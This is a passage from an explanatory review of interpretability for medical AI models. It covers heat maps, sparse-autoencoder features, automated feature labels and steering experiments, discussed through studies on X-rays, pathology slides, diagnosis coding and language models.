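For the invented X-ray, the radiologist would get one map for the drain feature and another for the lung-edge feature, along with each feature's share of the estimate. These shares come from dividing up the estimate, so zeroing a feature could change the estimate by a different amount than its share.

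Language models allow a mark that is easier to produce. They hold one activation for each token (a word or piece of a word), so an SAE gives each feature a strength on every token, and software can shade the text by that strength. The shading shows where the feature is active, which may not be where the evidence is, because each token's activation also carries information from the words around it.

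### Which words led to a diagnosis code

Hospitals turn clinical notes into codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) for billing and statistics. Many automatic coders use label attention. For every code, the model gives each token a weight and bases its decision on the weighted average of the activations. The weights also serve as an explanation, but they sometimes highlight odd words, such as "and" for code 998.59, postoperative wound infection.

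Wu, Wu and Sun (2024), in *Beyond Label Attention*, trained SAEs on the activations of such a model. They ablated the active features one at a time and recorded which codes lost the most probability. Each feature then had a list of typical words and a list of codes. The highlighted "and" carried a feature for failed wound healing, presumably picked up from the neighbouring words, so the highlight was more reasonable than it looked.

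The researchers then checked words like "and" across 8,000 notes. For 91% of the words that label attention had highlighted, the code in question was among the top ten that ablation had tied to the word's strongly active features. With a randomly weighted encoder, the figure was 37%. No person judged whether the links made medical sense. The ablation results also suggest that the features isolate a cause barely better than the words do. Removing the active features from the highlighted tokens lowered the top code's probability by 0.837 on average, with a total disturbance to other codes of 2.57. Removing the tokens altogether lowered it by 0.834, with a total disturbance of 2.64.

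In the human evaluation, a licensed physician and a medical scientist in training saw five tokens in context for each feature, four that strongly activate it and one intruder, and tried to pick out the intruder. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The experts succeeded for 49% of the features from a basic SAE and 56% from a variant, but also for 44% of the "features" from the random encoder. This suggests that much of the coherence was probably in the activations before any dictionary learning.

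*DILA* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2024), a companion paper, reports better results. It builds the dictionary into the coding model, so that every feature has a visible weight for every code. Two experts with the same qualifications found the intruder for 67% and 69% of features, against 43% and 42% for the entries of an ordinary label-attention layer. Its random baseline used tokens drawn at random (23% and 19%), which is much easier to beat than a random encoder, so the papers conflict less than they seem to.

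The experts also saw a feature with a summary written by a language model, and chose which of two sets of codes belonged to it. They were right 73% and 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Many of the misses occurred because the model had linked an understandable feature to the wrong codes. Elsewhere in the model, the code for athlete's foot was linked to ovarian cancer. These wrong links may be the most useful finding in either paper for an overseer, since a coder would spot one like this immediately. Repairing them is harder. When Wu and colleagues cut the wrong links for one overpredicted code, false alarms fell from 164 to 158 and missed cases rose from 66 to 68.

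Label attention is much faster to compute, taking 0.04 seconds, while a Shapley approximation took 62 minutes on a single note. But neither paper tested whether these explanations help a coder catch more wrong codes. Researchers have at least studied that kind of question in trials of heat maps with clinicians.

### A mark shows where, not what

When a heat map highlights the lower right lung, the model may have responded to the texture of the tissue, the drain that crosses it, or a faint mark the scanner left there. Any of these can produce the same patch of colour, and a radiologist who expects disease in that spot will probably take the map as confirmation.

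*ViTCNN*, which describes a system for diagnosing cervical and breast disease, reports that an expert checked some of the heat maps and confirmed that they matched known pathology. According to the paper, this demonstrated that the model relies on clinically meaningful regions and not on background artefacts. The maps may well be evidence that the model ignores the background, but they are not evidence that it ignores artefacts inside the marked regions or that it responds to the right property of those regions.

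*Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) reports a likely case of the latter in glaucoma, an eye disease. Doctors compare the size of the optic disc with the size of the cup inside it. The disc's size alone is not a sign of glaucoma. SHAP marked the disc, as a doctor would hope. But when the researchers enlarged the cut-out around the disc in only one class of images, a network trained on cut-out discs separated the classes perfectly (AUC 1.0). A network can evidently use size, and the heat map would look the same if it did.

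### Maps that ignore the model, and shortcuts nobody suspects

A heat map can also look right without depending on what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the output layer, and recomputing the maps. A map that reflects what the network learned should change substantially. Plain gradients passed this check, but guided backpropagation kept producing much the same picture, because it largely traces the edges in the image. On a chest X-ray, it could outline the ribs and heart and look anatomically plausible whatever the network had learned. Passing the check is a minimum requirement, since a map can change with the weights and still be wrong.

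A later study by Adebayo and colleagues, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), trained networks to rely on planted artefacts. Attribution and other explanations were poor at revealing an artefact that the user did not already know to look for, especially a subtle one such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also sometimes highlighted an artefact in networks that did not rely on it. This is a problem for overseers, who usually do not know in advance what the shortcut is.

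### Hiding the lungs

A cruder test, which doesn't use attribution, covers the medically relevant part of the image to see what the model can still do. Sourget and colleagues applied it to five conditions in 93,203 chest X-rays. They trained separate networks on whole images, on images without the lungs, and on the lungs alone. They cut along either the outline of the lungs or a rectangle, and the rectangular cut also removes the lungs' shape.

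Networks trained with a rectangle over the lungs still reached AUCs of 0.74 or more. For every condition, they beat a simple model that knew only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. This shows that information about the diagnosis exists outside the lungs, but an ordinary network might not use it. More tellingly, the networks trained on whole images did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible, in all five conditions. (Part of that gap may come from the cutting. A pair of lungs on a black background is an odd input, and the results improved markedly when the cut-out was a rectangle, which also takes in tissue around the lungs.)

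A radiology resident with five years' experience looked at a sample of the same kinds of images. The resident found 2 of the 35 cases of disease in which the lungs were hidden, and one of those was an enlarged heart that was still visible. The networks were mostly using information that a radiologist would not read from the images.

The SHAP maps gave only a partial explanation. On one image with an enlarged heart, they marked a pacemaker as well as the heart, and a clinician can see at once why a network might link the two. On images without lungs, they marked unremarkable patches near the edge of the film. A map of one image may also completely miss noise that a particular scanner spreads over the whole image, because that noise has no specific location to mark.

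### Disagreement on cancer slides

Attribution methods do not all measure the same thing, so their maps can differ. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (Costa da Silva, 2026) compared several, including SHAP, LIME and GradCAM++, on three networks that detect the spread of breast cancer in small images of lymph node tissue. GradCAM++ builds its map from the gradients of the network's last convolutional layer.

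GradCAM++ produced the most plausible maps, meaning those closest to the areas that pathologists had outlined as tumour. On the best network, the overlap between map and outline was 0.52 of their combined area, against 0.46 for SHAP. SHAP did best on faithfulness, which the study measured by how far the output falls as the highest-scoring pixels are removed (0.61, against 0.57 for GradCAM++). Both margins are small.

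The average Dice overlap between pairs of methods (twice the shared area divided by the sum of both areas) ranged from 0.52 to 0.71. Costa da Silva reads the upper end as a sign that the methods converge on what drives the decision, and suggests showing pathologists the regions that at least two of the three best-matched methods mark. However, the methods agree only partly. At a Dice of 0.71, two maps share about 55% of the area that either one marks, and at 0.52 they share about 35%.

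The comparison with pathologists covers only tumour images that the networks classified correctly, so an overseer can't use it to judge the maps for wrong predictions. More accurate networks also had maps closer to the pathologists' outlines, which the paper presents as indirect evidence that the networks had learned real pathology. But this correlation (0.81) is based on 15 data points from only three networks.

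Faithfulness tests of this kind have a weakness that Sundararajan and colleagues had warned about: removing pixels may lower the output because the altered image looks unlike anything in training. *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids this problem by studying models that read a whole slide as a collection of thousands of small patches. These models accept any number of patches, so the researchers could remove some without leaving a hole. They removed patches in order from highest score to lowest, then repeated the test from lowest to highest. If a map is faithful, the output should change early in the first run and late in the second.

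They ranked six methods and a random ordering across 60 combinations of dataset, patch encoder and model. The simplest method, running the model on each patch alone, had the best average rank, 1.8. LRP averaged 2.1 and integrated gradients 2.8. LRP ranked higher even though it violates one of the axioms behind integrated gradients (two networks with identical outputs can get different LRP scores), so the axioms are a weak guide to which map to trust. Attention maps, the most common kind in this field, did far worse and in many settings were hardly better than the random ordering.

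Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues also tried to identify what was in the regions that drove a model's predictions. One of their models predicts infection with human papillomavirus (HPV) from slides of head and neck tumours, with an AUC of 0.90. They used software to count the types of cell in the top-scoring tenth of patches on each HPV-positive slide. In one group of slides, 44% of these cells were inflammatory cells inside the tumour, a known sign of HPV. In another group, the inflammatory cells lay outside the tumour, and every slide came from the tonsil, where HPV tumours are common. The model may have recognised the organ rather than the infection in this second group.

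Tumour cells made up 74% of a third group, and a pathologist found none of the typical signs of HPV on five of its slides. The model may be using a sign of HPV that pathologists don't know about, or something in those patches unrelated to the virus. Cell counts can't show which, because the software counts only predefined cell types.

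## Naming features in natural language

To label a feature, a language model reads inputs on which the feature is strong and describes what they seem to share. Unlike a cell count, a label needs no predefined list of categories.

### From examples to a label to a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI set the pattern in 2023, when they had GPT-4 label the neurons (single entries of the activation) of an older language model, GPT-2 XL. Later researchers mostly label SAE features instead. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, survey this work. The usual procedure is:

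1. Run the model on many inputs and record the feature's strength on each.
2. Collect the inputs with the highest strengths, often between 5 and 20.
3. Give them to a language model, the labeller, and ask for a short description of what they share.
4. Give the description and some new inputs to another model, the judge, which predicts whether or how strongly the feature is active.
5. Compare the predictions with the true strengths.

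Suppose a language model reads radiology reports and one of its features has the label "chest tube". In simulation scoring, the judge sees the label and a sentence, and guesses the strength on every word:

| Word | True strength | Judge's guess |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 |
| chest | 3 | 6 |
| tube | 9 | 9 |
| was | 0 | 0 |
| removed | 3 | 0 |

The score is the correlation r between the two columns, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Both columns average 3. Multiplying each word's two deviations from the average and summing the products gives 54. The squared deviations sum to 54 for one column and 72 for the other, so r = 54/√(54 × 72) = 0.87. The judge's miss on "removed" lowered the score, and it could mean that the feature tracks what happens to tubes and not just tubes.

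In detection scoring, the judge estimates only whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage or image. Suppose the judge gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 to three passages where the feature is active, and 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 to three where it isn't. With a cut-off at 0.5, five of the six answers are right. The active passage has the higher probability in eight of the nine possible pairs of active and inactive passages, so the AUC is 0.89. The correlation between the probabilities and the true answers, coded as 1 and 0, is 0.65. A modest correlation can therefore occur with a fairly high AUC.

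Early scores were low, with only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL reaching a simulation score of 0.8. A low score could result from a bad label, a neuron with no describable meaning, or a weak judge. Feldhus and Kopf point out that a high score may also reflect the judge's own skill at matching patterns. These scores test whether a label describes what activates a feature, so a label can score well and still fail to predict how steering the feature changes the output.

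### Labels for X-rays

*An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAE-Rad, an early attempt to use such labels in medicine. It uses an SAE with 49,152 features, trained on the output of Rad-DINO, a model that turns a chest X-ray into 768 numbers. About 14 features are active on an average image. To label a feature, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the radiologists' reports for the ten images on which it was strongest, without seeing the X-rays, and looked for what the reports had in common. For a new X-ray, Claude merged the labels of the active features into the findings section of a report.

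On RadFact, which uses a language model to check each sentence against the radiologist's report, SAE-Rad scored 37.2. CheXagent, a specialised X-ray model, scored 36.9, and copying the report of the most similar training image scored 30.0. The best system at the time, MAIRA-2, scored 50.4. One radiologist also reviewed 165 sentences from 30 reports. SAE-Rad's sentences needed 7% fewer edits than the others, and "significant" errors were almost half as common.

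These results test the labels together, and a report can be mostly right even when some of the labels behind it are wrong. Labels distilled from reports are also limited to what radiologists write down. Suppose a feature responds to a letter that one hospital prints in the corner of an X-ray only when it is taken at the bedside. Because these patients are too ill to leave their beds, their reports often mention fluid, tubes and enlarged hearts, but they never mention the letter. The labeller would therefore label the feature as a disease.

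Abdulaal and colleagues describe their framework as "verifiably faithful" to the image model. They generated counterfactual images for a pacemaker feature and an enlarged-heart feature, and the images changed as one would expect from the labels. This gives some support for those two labels, but they cover only two of the 49,152 features.

In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on MedCLIP, the X-ray model in which Pedersen and colleagues had looked for traces of the chest drain. MedGemma, Google's medical model for text and images, labelled the features from the images themselves. For each feature, it received the 15 images with the highest strength and 15 from the middle of the range. MedGemma also acted as the judge, sorting 30 images on which the feature was active from 30 on which it was not.

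The researchers found 21 different labels for the dictionary's features with a detection accuracy of about 70% or more, the best at 82%, compared with two for MedCLIP's raw entries. The dictionary had sixteen times as many chances to produce such labels, because it has 8,192 features and the raw activation has only 512 entries. A judge that flipped a coin for each of the 60 images would reach 70% about once in 750 features. The distribution of scores is better evidence because it allows for the difference in numbers. Its overall shape is similar for features and raw entries, with a noticeably larger share of features at the top end. Scores also fell when the researchers shuffled the labels among the features, so the labels carry some information.

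The 21 labels overlap a good deal. One is "Pulmonary edema with cardiomegaly" and another is "Cardiomegaly with pulmonary edema", the same two findings (fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart) in reverse order. Nine of the 21 mention edema. The features may differ in ways that matter, but a radiologist couldn't tell from the labels.

### Labels for CT and MRI

Whole-body scans usually lack the written reports that often come with X-ray collections, so in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) had the labeller work from pictures and scan data. They used 909,873 two-dimensional slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans, and trained SAEs on two image models, BiomedParse (trained on medical images) and DINOv3 (trained on general images).

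MedGemma described the 100 features in each model, DINOv3 and BiomedParse, that seemed most clearly tied to particular organs. For each feature, it received five varied images from the feature's top 20, along with the scan type, orientation, anatomy shown and patient demographics. A separate run of MedGemma then received the same five images and five descriptions, four of them written for other features, and ranked the descriptions by fit. It ranked the correct description first for 83 of the 100 DINOv3 features and 70 of the 100 BiomedParse features, compared with an expected 20 from random guessing.

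This is an easier test than detection. The judge saw the images that had produced the label, so the result does not show that the label predicts anything about new images. The four wrong descriptions came from randomly chosen features, which makes them easy to rule out when, for example, they describe an abdomen and the images show a knee. The dataset also excludes scans with disease, so the labels mostly name anatomy, scan type and viewing plane, all of which a radiologist recognizes at a glance.

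Wesp and colleagues also trained SAEs on an untrained copy of BiomedParse, with random weights. Some of these SAEs explained up to 91.5% of the variance in the copy's activations but were poor at recognising anatomy (AUC of 0.651 at best, against about 0.91 for the full activations of the trained models). Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that an SAE's features are meaningful. The researchers also scored how consistently a feature's ten strongest images showed the same few organs. The untrained model scored 0.202, the trained BiomedParse 0.394 and DINOv3 0.714.

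The researchers left the untrained model out of the labelling test because they considered its features meaningless. This is unfortunate, because a fluent labeller might well describe even meaningless features, and a judge might match the descriptions to the right images. In Wu, Wu and Sun's study of diagnosis codes, a random encoder came uncomfortably close to the trained ones when experts looked for the intruder.

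The quality of the labels affected image search in one demonstration. A language model received the query "Axial CT of the abdomen and retroperitoneum in an elderly patient" and chose features by their labels. BiomedParse had no feature for abdominal CT alone, and its search returned images of the chest. DINOv3 had three such features, and its search returned images of the correct part of the body. Neither search captured the "elderly" part of the query.

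### Five medical experts and thirty features

All these studies use a model as the judge. *Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026) uses people instead. Bouchacourt and Brison work at Doctolib, a French health technology company, and their system searches medical literature. An existing model turns a question and each passage into lists of numbers, an SAE turns those lists into features, and the system returns the passages whose features best match the question's. The main version has 3,072 features, 64 of them active on any one text. Training also pulled each question's features towards those of relevant passages, so the SAE is part of the search engine as well as a way to explain it.

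For each feature, a small version of MedGemma read the five passages and five questions with the highest strengths, plus two passages on which the feature was inactive. It wrote a topic, a one- or two-sentence description and some keywords. The same model then judged new texts, none of them from the articles that had supplied the examples. A text counted as positive if the feature was among its 20 strongest. The researchers also tried two simpler descriptions, with these average results over 2,379 features:

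| What the judge received | r | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma's label | 0.440 | 0.739 |
| A list of typical words from the strongest texts | 0.439 | 0.732 |
| The strongest texts themselves | 0.308 | 0.665 |

Labels did better than raw examples, but only slightly better than a word list that needs no language model. They scored 0.440, against 0.210 for labels of the raw entries of the original activation. The score also depended on the judge, with the same labels giving an r of 0.482 for Gemma 3 and 0.360 for a small Qwen model.

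Five medical experts then did the judge's job on 30 features, with 15 passages on which the feature was active and 15 on which it was not. Each expert read the label and the passage and answered on a four-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". Their averaged answers reached r = 0.81 and an AUC of 0.92, and classified 27 of the 30 passages correctly. The three errors were all passages on which the feature was active.

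So doctors can use such labels to predict what a feature responds to, at least when the labels are good. Bouchacourt and Brison drew the 30 features at random from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, the top 2.5% of those they scored. The 0.92 is therefore not comparable with the 0.739 for all features, and doesn't show that doctors are better judges than MedGemma. The sample is also small. With 27 of 30 passages correct, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 97%. Averaging five people also evens out individual mistakes, so one doctor alone would probably do somewhat worse.

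The most useful thing in the paper for an overseer may be a failed search. The question was what laboratory monitoring newborns on oral retinoids need, and how often. (Retinoids are drugs related to vitamin A.) A passage about acne patients ranked fourth. The passage with the answer, about a severe skin disease present from birth, ranked twenty-third. Four labelled features account for much of the difference:

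| Feature | Question | Acne passage | Newborn passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.183 | 0.306 | 0.000 |
| Retinoids | 0.400 | 0.375 | 0.248 |
| Surveillance | 0.220 | 0.229 | 0.000 |
| Infant health | 0.400 | 0.000 | 0.109 |

The matching score is a sum of products, one for each feature, so the effect of each row is easy to calculate. "Infant health" adds 0.400 × 0.109 = 0.044 in favour of the right passage, while the other three features together add 0.157 in favour of the wrong one. A clinician can see that the system gave more weight to repeated words such as "laboratory" than to the patient group that was central to the question. Each label here comes with its effect on the output, which most labels lack.

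### What the dictionary was trained on

A dictionary has a fixed number of entries, and training assigns them to the patterns that most reduce reconstruction error. In general text, these are very common patterns. Many medical concepts are too rare in such text to get an entry, so they have no feature to label.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, tested this on Gemma 2, a family of language models from Google. They trained SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions with answers and compared them with GemmaScope, a public set of SAEs for the same models that had learned from general text. The medical dictionaries explained roughly 15 to 20% more of the variance. Their labels also read quite differently. These are some of the examples in the paper, with F1 on a scale from 0 to 1:

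| Medical SAE | F1 | GemmaScope | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious mononucleosis | 1.00 | Frequent use of "get" | 0.99 |
| Femur in orthopaedic injuries | 1.00 | The term "often" | 0.98 |
| Taste sensations | 0.94 | Articles "a" and "an" | 0.94 |
| Hair cells in the auditory system | 0.91 | "Overall" for summarisation | 0.91 |

Detection scores measure whether a label fits its feature, and they are almost the same for labels that help a clinician and labels that don't. A label like "the term 'often'" is accurate and easy to test, but it doesn't help a doctor who wants to know how the model reached a diagnosis. An engineer who picks features by score alone could therefore give a clinician a list of features for grammatical words, such as articles and auxiliary verbs.

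An SAE trained on domain text may also miss some of a model's faults. About 94% of the training examples came from one collection of medical entrance exam questions, which are tidier than hospital notes. The researchers also put all examples in a uniform format so that the SAE would not waste features on layout. But a model may use layout as a shortcut, and an SAE trained on text with a single layout is unlikely to have a feature for it. An overseer looking for faults probably needs a general SAE alongside the medical one.

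Labels also become less accurate when applied to different text. When Bouchacourt and Brison built labels from one collection of biomedical literature and applied them unchanged to five others, the correlation fell from 0.44 to between 0.23 and 0.33.

### How labels go wrong

Language models tend to write summaries that are too broad, as Feldhus and Kopf note, and a lenient test will not reveal this. Suppose a feature is active only on chest drains and the labeller writes "medical device in the chest". A judge then uses that label to decide which test images activate the feature. If the inactive images are ordinary X-rays without devices, the judge gets every answer right. If they all show pacemakers, the judge wrongly accepts every one and accuracy drops to 50%. Renzulli and colleagues chose their inactive images at random, which is a fairly lenient test, while some researchers use near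 misses like the pacemaker images. Using equal numbers of active and inactive images also makes labels for rare findings look more accurate than they are.

A feature may also respond to more than one thing. The labelling prompt for SAE-Rad asked for a single explanation and told Claude to avoid "or", so a feature that responds to either of two findings could not get a correct label. MedSAE has a feature labelled "Severe right-sided pneumothorax with significant subcutaneous emphysema and multiple lines/tubes in place", with a detection accuracy of 73%. This is an example of the chest drain problem, because when images show a collapsed lung, air under the skin and tubes together, nobody can tell which of these the feature responds to.

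Labels can be ambiguous even when doctors write them. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Metzger, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on "chest pain", "ST segment" (part of a heart tracing) and "troponin" (a blood test for damage to the heart muscle). One physician might label it "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina". Those are different diagnoses, and the feature may stand for neither. Metzger and colleagues recommend keeping every reviewer's label and reporting how much the reviewers agree. They also regard features as a tool for auditing a model, not for showing that its advice is correct.

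The strongest examples can also make a label too narrow. In Bouchacourt and Brison's search engine, a feature labelled "pandemic impact" was active on the question "What is the impact of kidney stones on quality of life?" and on the passage that answered it, neither of which mentions a pandemic. The feature probably responds to the burden of a health problem in general, and its strongest examples happened to come from research on a pandemic. Likewise, a feature labelled "venous thromboembolism prevention" (preventing blood clots in the veins) was active on a passage about preventing Alzheimer's disease and helped that passage rank second in a search about aneurysms.

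One would expect this if labels describe the top of the range and most activity lies lower. Bouchacourt and Brison also had the judge rate texts on which a feature was only weakly active. When the feature was among a text's five strongest, the judge gave an average probability of 0.461. For ranks 46 to 64 it gave 0.127, not far above the 0.061 for inactive features. Their main scores exclude the 44 of 64 active features that rank below 20. A feature may even stand for different things at different strengths, and then no single label is right. O'Neill and colleagues guard against this by taking examples from each tenth of the range, and MedSAE's images from the middle of the range serve a similar purpose.

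A short name can leave it unclear what a feature represents. O'Neill and colleagues list a "Lapse Feature" with an F1 of 0.97 and two examples, a prolapsed heart valve and a prolapsed uterus. The feature could represent prolapse, where an organ slips out of place, or just the letters "lapse". Testing it on "relapse" and "collapse" would show which.

Clinicians are least likely to notice a bad label when it is written in good medical prose. MedSAE prompted MedGemma to be "precise and creative", and the resulting labels include "Right upper lobe consolidation with possible cavitation" and infiltrates "likely due to pulmonary edema or infectious process". In a radiology report, "possible" expresses doubt about a patient, but it has no clear meaning in a label, since a feature is either stronger on images with cavities or it isn't. MedGemma was trained on many reports in which these phrases occur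 together, so it can add the second phrase whether or not the images support it. MedGemma also judges the labels, so it may accept the addition for the same reason.

Similarly, one SAE-Rad report lists fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and a dialysis catheter, and concludes that the patient may have fluid overload from kidney failure. A doctor could reasonably infer that from the catheter. But the reader can't tell whether the image model represented kidney failure, a label mentioned it, or Claude added it while writing up the findings. An engineer could find out by checking the labels. For a long label, the engineer could also delete one phrase at a time and rescore the label each time. If "Severe pulmonary edema with significant air trapping and subcutaneous emphysema" still scores 82% when cut to "severe pulmonary edema", the test doesn't support the rest of the label.

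## When a label does not predict what an intervention does

Most labels describe what switches a feature on, not what later layers do with it. The label "chest tube" fits whether the feature raises the estimate of pneumothorax, lowers it or has no effect on it.

A feature can be active on text about one subject and, when amplified, make the model write about another. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active on text about business competition. Amplifying it makes the model write about war. The labels "competitive business" and "war" are each partly right, since the feature seems to be for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

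### Early tests, and labels based on outputs

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested the labels GPT-4 had written for a sample of 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. The neurons were active only 64% of the time on new sentences that fitted their labels, and the labels covered only half of the text that activated the neurons.

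They also tested interventions by patching. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, then copying in their values from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers ran tests like this for numbers, verbs, times and places. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random. Neurons whose activity closely tracked the relevant words changed it much more often, so the layers contained usable neurons that the labels failed to identify. However, no single neuron could change an answer by itself, so part of the problem was using individual neurons as the unit of analysis.

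SAE features have the same problem. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes one that makes a model produce words about reputation, although the inputs that activate it have no simple description.

An obvious remedy is to base the label on how the feature affects the model's outputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways to do this. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its last activation into a score for every token, then lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The second runs the model on 32 random prompts with and without the feature amplified, then lists the tokens whose scores change most. In both methods, a language model then writes a label from the list.

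To test a label, Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified its feature while the model continued openings such as "I think", then did the same with two random features. A judge had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the label, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. For one group of SAE features in Gemma 2, the judge was right for 49% of input-based labels and for 55% and 57% of the two kinds of output-based label. Combining both sources raised this to about 66%. Output-based labels were generally worse at predicting what activates a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call their output test "fairly noisy".

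### Input scores and output scores

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each feature two scores. Both use the 20 tokens with the highest values when the feature's direction is multiplied by the model's output matrix. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplified the feature after the neutral opening "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the model became to produce a token from the list.

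Two of their features show how far the scores can diverge:

| | "Primary" feature | "Hair" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 8 | 22 |
| Input score | 0.82 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.81 |
| Text under steering | "school school school", at high strength | "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess" |

Among 100 features sampled from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, those in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern was reversed, and in between both scores were low. Few features scored high on both. An input score of zero means only that a feature's inputs differ from the words the direction favours, so the inputs may still be describable.

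Arad and colleagues recommend discarding features with low output scores before steering. They report that this made steering two to three times better than the published results on AxBench, a benchmark that scores steered text from 0 to 2. Filtering their own features raised the score from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. Asking the model to write about the topic instead of steering it scored about 1.07.

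In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes separate labels for a feature's inputs and its effects, tests them, and revises them for up to ten rounds. Both labels passed their tests for 215 of the 250 features. Of those 215, the two labels meant the same thing for 29%. For 64% the meanings differed but had a sensible link, and for 7% the researchers found no link. One feature responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

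How worrying this is depends on what counts as a difference. Liu and colleagues' middle group includes a feature that responds to tourism and promotes place names such as Malibu, and most overseers would be content with "tourism" as its label. The same group includes a feature that responds to the word "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel". A psychiatrist checking a chatbot would want to know that, and could not learn it from the label "isolation". In a sample of 100 features, Gur-Arieh and colleagues judged 41% of label pairs to be similar and 13% to have no clear relation.

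There is also evidence that careful input-based labels can predict effects quite well. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used forum posts on chemistry, law, biology and other subjects, whose writers had tagged them by topic. They labelled a feature with the tag whose posts it picked out best. Steering with the feature then brought that topic into the text nearly as well as asking for it. They had expected to need the output score to find such features, but leaving it out made little difference. They tested the 50 best matches on each forum and tuned the strength for every feature, so the result is weak evidence about an average label. Jørgensen and Hansen still describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

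*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing features by activation statistics alone gives suboptimal steering across several methods and tasks. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), 2.7% of features at layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model and 46% at layer 36 did not respond at any strength tested. A feature with no measured effect may just have needed stronger steering.

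### The steering grid

Researchers often confirm a label by steering one feature at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that this test is one cell of a larger table. The columns are negative and positive strengths, and the rows are the feature alone, several features together, and random directions that disturb the activation by the same amount.

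One of their features, in the small model Qwen3-1.7B, had the label "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on answers like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They asked eight questions about the model's identity, such as "Are you sentient?", and collected 12 answers to each at every strength c. (A typical activation here has a length of about 1,600, so 500 is a push of roughly a third.)

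| Strength c | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

Suppressing the feature removed disclaimers, as expected from its label, but amplifying it removed them too. At +500, the model often adopted a contemplative voice instead, with lines such as "I ponder on the nature of thought". An engineer who tried only negative strengths would have concluded that the label was right.

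Whether this is a second meaning or a model breaking down depends on how one measures coherence. The usual software check flags very short answers and words or characters repeated many times in a row, and it found none at +500. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also counted the answers that had a reasonably varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word sequence. Only 12 of the 96 answers passed, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Most of the contemplative answers repeated the same phrases. Another feature, labelled "metaphysical questions", showed a similar rise and fall. In that case the fall was plain breakdown, because 89% of the answers at +1000 were loops or jumbled words.

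The cleaner case comes from Gemma 2, where steering a feature with a similar label by −200 lowered the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97% to 61% and raised the share written as "we" from 6% to 100%. Of these answers, 89% passed the stricter check. Since 61% still contained a disclaimer, the new voice usually appeared alongside the old one. A search through 50 Qwen features found no further convincing case. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen don't estimate how common such switches are, partly because Qwen's text breaks down at the steering strengths needed to see them.

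They then suppressed three Qwen features together: the disclaimer feature and two others labelled "philosophy of mind" and "wonder/cosmos". Suppressing any one of them at −500 left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact. Although none of the three labels suggests a connection with recipes, suppressing all three at −500 produced a tomato soup recipe that kept its layout but contained meaningless codes, such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+".

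Three changes at once also disturb the activation more than one does. For a fair comparison, the researchers doubled the strength for the single feature and for the random directions, which made the overall disturbance about the same:

| Change | Answers with placeholder codes |
|---|---|
| The three features together | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| The philosophy feature alone, at double strength | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
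| 50 random directions, at double strength | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |
| Five other sets of three features | 0 of 360 |

Size alone therefore does not explain the codes. The other sets, in the bottom row, did a different kind of damage. The ordinary check flagged between 8% and 54% of their answers as broken, against 4% for the original three. The result concerns only one unusual type of damage and is based on just seven answers.

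In the other two models, random directions also did much less damage than the features. Amplifying three features in Gemma broke 58% of answers to unrelated tasks, while random directions of the same size broke 1.7%. In Llama 3.1, suppressing three features broke 21%, suppressing one feature equally hard broke 12.5%, and random directions broke none. The 21% and 12.5% are too close to distinguish, so part of the apparent joint effect in Llama may come from making a larger change rather than from combining features.

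### Choosing what a clinical model may use

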